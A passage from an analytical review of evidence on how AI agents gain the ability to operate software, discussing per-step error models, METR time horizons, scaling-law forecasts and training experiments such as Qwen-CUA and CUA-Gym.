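*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that people misread slow progress on short tests. The table sets *s* at 50% and shows the per-step accuracy an agent needs each time the task doubles in length.

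| Steps completed half the time | Accuracy per step | Improvement on the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 points |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 points |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 points |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| 128 | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

When per-step accuracy is high, halving the error rate doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Task length can therefore keep doubling while per-step accuracy rises by smaller and smaller amounts, and someone who looked only at per-step accuracy would conclude that progress was stopping.

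By the same arithmetic, an agent that finishes the 318-step task 95% of the time can leave an uncorrected error in only about one step in 6,200.

So diminishing returns on short tests do not count against any of the three readings. The formula also does not support one reading over the others, because *p* can rise through more pretraining, more practice or a better harness.

### Ord's half-life model

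Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of skilled-human time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, a constant "hazard rate". Success then decays as radioactive atoms do. If *T*₅₀ is the length of task the agent completes half the time, it completes a task of length *t* with probability

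S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. METR (2026) has stressed that a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work independently.

Under this model, the tasks an agent can complete become much shorter as the required reliability rises. The length it completes 80% of the time is about a third of *T*₅₀, falling to about a seventh for 90%, a seventieth for 99%, and a seven-hundredth for 99.9%. Ord checked the 80% figure against METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about one to four, close enough to the predicted one to three given the noise.

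The model assumes that a task is a chain of parts that must all succeed, that each minute of work carries the same risk of failure in every task, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. It fit the data fairly well, which Ord took as indirect evidence that tasks are such chains and that agents recover poorly. Human success fell more slowly than a constant risk per minute would predict. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

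The fit did not hold up. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ).

In the Weibull curve, λ sets the overall length of task. The hazard rises if *k* is above 1, stays constant if it is 1 and falls if it is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were mostly about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with *k* = 0.6 does better on very long tasks than its half-life implies, but worse on very short ones. If its 50% horizon is ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes under the half-life model and about half a minute under the Weibull curve. METR's curve, which fits slightly better, puts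 the 99% horizon about twenty times higher than the Weibull does. The data don't establish how short a task must be for an agent to complete it 99% of the time, roughly the reliability one would want for paying bills.

### Whether steps fail independently

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that falling hazard curves like these cannot show that agents get better at recovering as they work, because the curves mix tasks of different difficulty. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and that every hour an agent fails 50% of its surviving attempts on hard tasks and 5% on easy ones. In the first hour 27.5% of all attempts fail, in the second 20.5% of those left, and in the third 14.8%. The rate falls because easy tasks make up a growing share of the remaining attempts, even though the agent hasn't improved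 on either kind of task.

Running the same task several times helps separate the task's difficulty from what happens during an attempt. Zhao cites an anonymous paper that did this with METR's data and found that the hazard of failure rises during a task. But the inference also depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be as a short task.

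Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. When the chain had 24 steps, 697 of the 800 attempts got every step right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, only 573 attempts got them all right. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew to 96. For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little from the request for more answers. Lengthening a task can thus make an agent less accurate even on the early steps, so an accuracy measured on short tasks will be too high to put into *p*ⁿ.

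Sinha and colleagues found a different kind of dependence, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without first writing out any reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn but had made a mistake in more than half of the runs within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, with no sign that the benefit of size was diminishing.

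The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did, and making them larger did not fix this. One would expect this from a system that continues a text the way its apparent author would.

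Two remedies did work. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without that training, deleting old answers from the context reduced the problem, and a harness can do that automatically. Reasoning also lengthened the chains of steps a model could complete in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the largest models that answered directly could add no more than six.

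An agent operating software, unlike a model adding numbers, can often see that something has gone wrong and undo it. METR's researchers read failed attempts by successive models and found that the newer ones adapted better to mistakes instead of repeating them, though they still struggled where feedback was unclear. Because *p*ⁿ assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, it underestimates the success rate of agents that repair their errors and overestimates that of agents whose errors lead to more errors.

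The dictionary experiment is evidence against reading 1, since a larger model alone did not stop errors from spreading. It is still compatible with reading 2, because the remedies were a general habit of reasoning and a tidier context, and neither required practice in the software that the agent would later use.

### The missing record of software use

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, bet against reliable computer use by the end of 2026 because the web contains an enormous amount of text but no comparable record of people using software. Patel quotes the start-up Mechanize, which compared this shortage to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Su (2025), in *Computer Use*, makes the related point that the web has finished research papers but little record of the reading, failed experiments and revision that produced them. Similarly, an archive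 of invoices doesn't record the clicks that produced them.

Reinforcement learning can generate the missing experience, but Patel expected it to be slow. An agent might have to work for two hours, processing images throughout, before anyone could check the result. If the 318-step task takes two hours and the agent succeeds 4% of the time, it works for about 49 hours per success. About two in three batches of ten attempts contain no success, which leaves a method that learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones without any good attempts to compare. In pretraining, by contrast, 318 tokens of text provide 318 predictions, each with a known answer.

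The main reply is that developers can supply the missing data by building environments and running thousands of copies of the agent at once, and can shorten the feedback delay by checking the work along the way instead of only at the end. If they divide the 318-step task into ten equal parts and start the agent at the beginning of each, it succeeds on about 73% of them. Nearly every batch then has both successes and failures to learn from, and developers can join the parts as the agent improves.

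Patel considered two versions of this reply: training on text might already teach a model much about how interfaces work, or models that write good web code could generate millions of toy interfaces to practise on. Patel doubted that either would bring quick progress. Training models on checkable mathematics and coding problems looks simple in hindsight, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and computer use seemed harder and had less data. By the time of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, however, companies were building many training environments.

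Spending more on manufactured environments doesn't automatically remove their limits. A checking program catches only the mistakes its author thought of, and a copy of a website may lack the pop-ups and unusual cases of the real one. Su lists as an open question whether models trained in such copies will generalise strongly to real software that differs from them. Results from training experiments matter more to this question than further theory.

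Patel's argument weakens reading 1 and, to a lesser degree, reading 2, which could still be right if text has taught models most of what they need to know about interfaces. The reply about environments is a reason to still expect capable agents, but only if someone scales up practice, which is reading 3.

### What people find easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. If this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, extends to office work, an AI that can prove theorems might still be unable to use a drop-down menu.

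Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more careful version of the evolutionary explanation. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution cannot have stored our skills ready-made. But it could have improved the brain's design and learning methods, especially for abilities that are both ancient and important to survival, such as seeing and moving. AI has to make up for worse learning methods with more data. Erdil therefore expected mathematics, software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be among the earlier kinds of work that AI automates, and the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics to be automated later.

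It doesn't obviously follow from this explanation that computer use should be hard. Spreadsheets are more recent than mathematics, and humans did not evolve to fill in forms. Reading a screen does require vision, and on an Epoch AI podcast Erdil also discussed agency and common sense as skills for which the paradox still holds. But the shortage of data, which is also Patel's argument, is the part of the theory that applies most clearly to software.

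Su calls computer use a modern Moravec's paradox, though for reasons that have little to do with evolution. Mathematics and code follow formal rules, whereas every website has its own conventions. GitHub has "issues", Jira has "tickets" and Trello has "cards" for roughly the same thing. Some shops require a login before payment and others afterwards. Users also leave much out of their instructions, such as which brand of groceries they buy and when they would accept a cheaper one. Much working knowledge exists only in people's habits, such as the approval a company requires for certain purchases. Su thinks it implausible that a single fixed model could capture all of this.

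In the best reply to the general paradox, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) argues that nobody has tested it and that its examples are selectively chosen. Researchers don't discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks make human and machine difficulty look like opposites. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field in about 2012. Narayanan suggests that a lack of verifiers, which are quick and accurate ways to check an answer, may better explain which tasks are hard for AI.

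Narayanan slightly overstates his case when he says the paradox has no predictive power. Erdil used it in 2024 to forecast early success in mathematics, and that forecast has held up well. But mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so early success there supports Narayanan's explanation as much as Erdil's.

The evolutionary argument is a weak objection to all of the readings. Su's version is stronger, because neither pretraining nor practice in other programs can supply the rules of a website that doesn't exist yet or a company's unwritten approval process. That would count against reading 3 as well as readings 1 and 2. A new employee doesn't know these things on the first day either, but learns them by reading the screen and asking colleagues. Su's objection defeats these readings only if agents cannot learn to do the same.

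## Comparisons across models of different ability

The easiest way to test whether agents can learn unfamiliar rules as a new employee does is to compare existing models. If skill with software follows from general ability, models that do better on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming should also be better agents, by a predictable amount.

### Predicting agent scores from other tests

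A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes with the computing power used to train it. Researchers normally find one by training a series of models that differ only in scale, which is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used models that others had already trained, and called the result an observational scaling law.

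They began with the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight tests, covering subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to reduce the eight scores to a few underlying abilities. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then another sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first sum, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

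They then related these factors to computing power. The models came from 21 families, each consisting of models of different sizes trained in a similar way. Within a family, the general factor *S* rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the pretraining computing power *C*:

*S* = *θ* log *C* + *ν*.

The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing power.

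The last step is to fit scores on some harder test, such as one for agents, to the factors. With a single factor, the predicted success rate is

*A* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*βS* + *α*)),

where *α* depends on how hard the test is and *β* on how much general ability helps. Together, the two formulas imply that each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds of success by the same number. If that number is three, a family of models that starts at 10% goes to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Progress looks fast in the middle and slow at both ends, even though *S* rises steadily throughout.

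To study agents, Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. They set aside the best tenth of the models on each, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and fitted the curve to the rest. The curve accurately predicted the scores of the models they had set aside, even though those scores were more than ten points higher than any used to fit it. Programming skill contributed heavily to the predictions.

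This is fairly good evidence that general ability makes better agents. When the study was done, most agents were pretrained models with a prompt and no practice in the software, so agentic training probably explains little of the pattern. But the linear relationship between computing power and ability was measured on models that had only been pretrained, while the agent scores came from models trained further to follow instructions. The computing power used to train GPT-4 and Claude 2 was also secret, so the study never followed a single set of models from computing power to agent skill. Since many of the models could read only text, the tasks can't have required looking at a screen. The result fits reading 2, pretraining plus light fine-tuning, for agents that work through text.

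### Turning ability into dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used the same approach to forecast how good the best agents would be a year later. They compared six methods, each based on either the computing power used to pretrain a model or the model's release date. Some methods predicted scores directly, while others first estimated general ability, measured by the main factor from a principal component analysis or by the model's Elo rating from a website where people choose between two models' answers. To test the methods, they fitted them to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

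| Route to the predicted score | Typical error starting from computing power | Typical error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the main factor | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The two most accurate methods both started from the model's release date, which contains no information about how developers trained it. These methods probably did well because the date reflects everything developers had improved by then, including algorithms, the amount of pretraining and the training that follows it. The ranking is uncertain because there were few leading models to test on. If the ranking is right, though, the best forecasting method can't be used to distinguish between the three readings.

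Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' scores by using release date to predict Elo rating, and Elo rating to predict score. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified. The leaders scored a little above 80%, with Anthropic reporting 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast was about six points too high, which is respectable given that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62.2% with the best public harness. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too low, because their method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

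They also forecast 66% on the hacking challenges of Cybench, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which experts score 1. None of the three tests involves operating software through a screen. In computer use, by contrast, OSWorld scores ended 2025 above most forecasts. The forecasters and methods differed, but the contrast hints that one general factor may not improve both kinds of skill at the same rate.

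The study also shows how much a harness could matter. With the study's own simple harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs, little more than half of what it fixed with the best public harness. For the models of early 2025, this result is a problem for reading 1, which allows no elaborate harness.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, since 60% on one may be a greater achievement than 80% on another. Time horizons avoid this problem, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates them. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. One can write that curve as

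P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)ᶜ),

where *t* is the task's length, *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon and *c* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For the agents in METR's original study, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average.

The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have full instructions, and a program can score the result. The human times come from people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time.

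A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some failures are therefore quite predictable, and a user who learns which tasks an agent can do will have a lower failure rate than the average.

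### Computer use in the 2025 comparison

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tests that other groups had built. In mathematics, science questions and software, leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. In computer use, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. That is 1 to 2.5 minutes, relative to the 100 minutes that METR took as typical for its own software tasks.

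However, horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others, and METR put them about two years behind. That lag is consistent with a factor of 50, which is between five and six doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months.

The size of the gap is quite uncertain. For OSWorld, METR had only one overall score per agent, so it had to assume how steeply success fell with task length. It used the length of recorded demonstrations as the human times. It also warned that estimates can be badly wrong when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the tasks in the test.

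Inaccurate clicking explains some of the gap. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But agents were also far behind on WebArena, a set of website tasks. Something other than clicking was holding them back there, because they could read the page's underlying structure and didn't need to find coordinates on a picture.

So in early 2025, models with enough general ability for an hour or more of programming had enough skill for only a minute or two of computer use. A supporter of reading 1 can use the formula from Ruan and colleagues to reply that computer use may depend on general ability just as much as programming does (the same *β*) but be harder (a lower *α*), in which case larger models will reach the same level later. The similar growth rates fit this explanation, but they fit equally well if developers were adding practice in both areas.

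If the horizon for computer use had kept doubling every four months from two minutes in March 2025, it would have reached about an hour in November 2026. OSWorld is a poor test of that extrapolation because, according to Epoch AI, its median task takes a person less than two minutes. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that a similar analysis based on chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, which is a reason for caution about extending a horizon from one kind of task to another.

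### The 2026 update

By early 2026 the best models were finishing most of METR's tasks, which made their time horizons hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The long-run doubling time had been about seven months, which METR (2026) had confirmed in January with an enlarged set of tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, Cotra's median forecast had been 24 hours by the end of the year. She thought this much too low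 in March, but it was close to METR's result, although the tasks had changed since she made it.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the measured times humans took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual people differ.

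Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that took 30. Above and below that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A surge in the horizon between two and 30 minutes does not necessarily mean that the underlying ability is improving faster.

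Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports less impressive results on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links the strong results in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference is in how well models perform, not whether they improve. This difference is ambiguous in the same way as the gap in computer use.

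### What happens at higher reliability

In 2025 Anson Ho of Epoch AI used METR's curve to calculate how much a model's time horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, partly to explain why people still wrote their own email. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1 and makes the horizon four times shorter, which corresponds to *c* = 1. A 99% success rate means odds of 99:1, so the horizon would be 99 times shorter than an hour, or about 36 seconds.

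The same calculation for computer use, starting from a horizon of two minutes, gives just over one second, which is about enough time for one click.

Newer results change the numbers substantially. The table adds GPT-5 and METR's highest figure from November 2026. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes comes from a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The values in the 99% column come from extending each curve as Ho did. The ranges in the last row come from assuming that success falls with task length either as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or as it did for GPT-5.

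| Result | 50% | 80% | 99%, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | about 1 hour | about 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |
| METR's longest horizon, November 2026 | 27 hours | 5 to 7 hours, extrapolated | 6 to 16 minutes |

GPT-5 more than doubled the 50% horizon, but its extrapolated 99% horizon is slightly shorter. The ability to do short tasks without mistakes almost certainly didn't get worse. The extrapolation is very sensitive to the slope of the curve, which is one reason METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons. If it is right, Ho's estimate of "under a minute" for software work would now be several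 minutes, about the length of many office chores. Fithian's finding complicates this, because an agent that is unreliable on 30-minute tasks may be hardly more reliable on two-minute ones.

Models perform much worse on the messier tasks people do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the 80% horizons expected from models' general ability with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The expected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios imply that the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes and the expected horizons about six hours, which agrees with the five to seven hours in the table. General ability therefore seems to predict performance on METR's tasks quite well but overestimate performance on real work.

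Some of the shortfall may come from tasks that were impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would look much shorter. Impossible tasks don't explain the whole shortfall, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of general ability.

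### Why a rising trend cannot separate the readings

A simple formula makes it clear why releases that add both pretraining and agentic training are poor evidence for choosing between the readings. Suppose an agent's score *A* depends on its pretraining *P* and its agentic training *T* according to

*A* = *aP* + *bT*,

and that each new release adds one unit of both. If scores rise by 12 points per release, then *a* + *b* = 12. Pretraining could be contributing all 12 points, or six, or none, and the graph of scores would look exactly the same. Reading 1 needs *b* to be close to zero and reading 3 needs it to be large, but no number of further releases on this pattern would reveal which is right.

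High correlations between tests suggest a single general ability, but this evidence has the same weakness. Across 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every test ranks the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost everything, which raises the correlations, including those with METR's time horizons. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at both algebra and filling in forms, whether or not the two skills are related.

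### Models that match in general ability

A better comparison would test whether models of equal general ability operate software equally well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* comes closest to this. It ran a principal component analysis on a large collection of test scores. The main factor, general ability, accounted for about half the variation, much less than in the older models that Ruan and colleagues studied. The analysis then looked for patterns in the remaining variation.

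It found one further factor, on which models scored high if they did better than their general ability would suggest on OSWorld, on OSUniverse (another test of computer use) and on The Agent Company, which simulates office work. These models also tended to do worse than expected on the hardest mathematics and some vision tests. Anthropic made the five models with the highest scores, and OpenAI made the five with the lowest, including GPT-5.

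Because the method makes this factor uncorrelated with general ability, models of equal general ability can differ in it. Epoch AI connects the difference to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. It contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each skill separately and improve them all only because customers want them all. The second factor is some evidence for the contingent world, and so for reading 3.

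The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The factor was only borderline statistically significant, and many of the scores were missing, so Epoch AI filled them in from similar models. The ranking is also odd, because the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest value even though it came before the October upgrade that could click on a screenshot. Either the factor reflects something broader than computer use, or the filled-in scores made the June version look too much like its successors.

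The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four months apart. That is a short time to pretrain a new model, so the ability to click in the right place probably came from training after pretraining. This would fit Aggarwal and Welleck's history of computer use. But outsiders don't know what Anthropic changed between June and October, and the upgrade also improved the model's programming.

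## Training experiments: model size against practice in software

Other developers have published how they trained their agents and how the scores changed. These experiments come closest to separating the three readings, because some give the same model more practice and others give a larger model the same practice.

### Qwen-CUA's training

*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) gives the fullest account. Its agent, also called Qwen-CUA, receives only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard, with no access to a page's underlying structure, APIs or a command line. The agent's model has 397 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token.

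The team built environments from imitations of popular web services and from real desktop programs, with about 40,000 tasks that a program can check. Its nearly 100,000 virtual processors could run tens of thousands of environments at once. Some tasks leave out necessary information, which a simulated user supplies only if the agent asks. Others are long workflows divided into phases. Once a program confirms the end state of one phase, the team can save it as the starting point of the next. This makes long workflows easier to build and check, and the agent still trains on the complete workflow.

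Training started with demonstrations. People recorded complete workflows on desktops containing personal files, and in professional software such as the 3D program Blender, where an agent would rarely find the right steps by trial and error. A model then wrote reasoning for each recorded step. Teacher models added demonstrations of tasks that the agent still failed.

Reinforcement learning came next. The team let the agent try each candidate task eight times and kept those it solved at least once but not every time. During training, the agent attempts a task 16 times and a program gives each attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The attempt's "advantage" is

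*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*,

where *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 attempts succeed completely and 12 fail completely, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so very hard and very easy tasks would waste computing power. Every action in an attempt also gets the same advantage, including the useless clicks in a successful one.

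A full run has 1,000 updates with up to 2,048 attempts each, for a total of up to about two million, and takes five days on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Kokotajlo guessed in 2023 that 100 million long examples would be enough. Two million attempts is a fiftieth of that number, and each attempt is far shorter than eleven days.

### Adding practice and adding parameters

The Qwen Team compared Qwen-CUA with its general model Qwen3.7. It also applied the same recipe to a model with over a trillion parameters, which it called Qwen-CUA-Max. The table gives the scores from August 2026 on OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor with longer workflows.

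| Test | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA | Qwen-CUA-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 73.3% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary completion | 2.5% | 18.5% | 21.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 22.5% | 48.4% | 53.3% |

Specialised training added 12.9 points on OSWorld-Verified and 16 points of binary completion on OSWorld 2.0, while the extra parameters added 1.4 and 2.7 points respectively. Points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, but the difference is still large when measured by failures. On OSWorld-Verified, specialised training roughly halved the failure rate, from 26.7% to 13.8%, and enlarging the model cut the remaining failures by a tenth.

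Qwen-CUA differs from Qwen3.7 in its demonstrations, its reinforcement learning and the number of screenshots it keeps in view, so the result can't be attributed to practice alone. When the team ran Qwen3.7 itself, it also switched off the model's reasoning before each answer, although it took most of the scores for comparison models from official reports. Qwen3.7 had almost certainly had plenty of practice already, since it solved 73% of the tasks. The comparison therefore measures the effect of additional specialised training and provides little evidence about how a model with no practice would do.

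The comparison of sizes is cleaner but covers only two sizes. The gain of 1.4 points on 360 tasks amounts to about five tasks, and it is smaller than the standard error from sampling alone, which is about 1.8 points for a score of 86%. The number of parameters also rose only about two and a half times, which is a small increase if ability grows with the logarithm of computing power. Qwen-CUA-Max also wrote 45% fewer tokens per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benefit of size that the scores don't show.

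The team also published scores for successive versions of Qwen-CUA, but warned that the trend is not a controlled scaling result, because it had changed the teacher models, the demonstrations and the mix of tasks between versions.

The final round of reinforcement learning added little. The score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, then slipped to 0.762 by the end. The team chose the highest-scoring version, which slightly inflates the result. Most of the advantage over Qwen3.7 therefore probably came from the demonstrations and other earlier training. Earlier rounds of reinforcement learning may have helped indirectly, because the team used each round's model to decide which demonstrations to collect next.

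### The same practice at two sizes

A better design is to give a small model and a large one the same practice, and test both before and after. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CUA-Gym* with two Qwen3.5 models, of 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

The experiments first required enough tasks to train on. One coding agent builds the starting state of the software and a version in which the task is complete. Another writes the checking program from the task description, without access to the first agent's scripts, so that the program checks the result rather than the steps that produced it. The two agents revise their work until the program correctly distinguishes the finished state from the unfinished one. This process produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments (16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications). The training runs used about a third of the tasks.

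| Test | 35 billion, before | 35 billion, after | 397 billion, before | 397 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

With four measurements per test, one can do what a series of commercial releases does not allow and separate the two effects. Let *P* be 0 for the small model and 1 for the large one, and let *T* be 0 before the extra practice and 1 after it. Then

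*A* = *A*₀ + *aP* + *bT* + *cPT*,

where *A*₀ is the small model's first score and *c* measures whether practice helps the large model more. On OSWorld-Verified, *a* is 7.7 points, *b* is 7.6 and *c* is 2.8. Practice thus did as much for the small model as an elevenfold increase in size, and it did even more for the large model.

The results on WebArena's website tasks are very different, with *a* at 13.2 points, *b* at only 3.7 and *c* at −1.7. The websites in that test were not among the 94 imitations, but the desktop programs used in training were of the same general kinds as those in OSWorld, such as office software, browsers and image editors. So practice seems to have helped most with familiar kinds of software, and size with unfamiliar websites. The exact numbers are less reliable than this contrast, because the larger training runs were not repeated with different random seeds and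 both models had already been through Qwen's own post-training.

Reinforcement learning mattered more here than in the last round of Qwen-CUA. A warm-up on 3,578 recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the small model at about 53%, slightly below where it began, so the gain came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have mattered less in Qwen-CUA's last round because that model had already learned from many more demonstrations.

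Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of practice, training the small model on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. It scored higher with more tasks, and its score showed no sign of levelling off in the largest run. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on recordings of Claude. Spreading 3,000 recordings over 80 environments instead of 10 improved results modestly, and doubling the recordings to 6,000 across the 80 environments improved them considerably more. They conclude that more recordings cannot replace a variety of environments, but they did not test this directly by trying 6,000 recordings in the 10 environments.

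With practice, the agent also began to issue several actions at once when their results were predictable, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format. This shortened its attempts by 33% to 45%. It still acted one step at a time when it had to wait for a network response or check a dialogue box. Training did not reward this habit directly, but an agent that finished within the step limit received more reward.

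### A small agent against trillion-parameter models

In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, the Agents-A1 Team (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that practice can make up for a very large difference in size. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Agents-A1, on long records of searching, engineering, scientific work and tool use, averaging 45,000 tokens each. It first trained specialist models for different kinds of work, then trained a single model to match the relevant specialist's predictions on the single model's own attempts.

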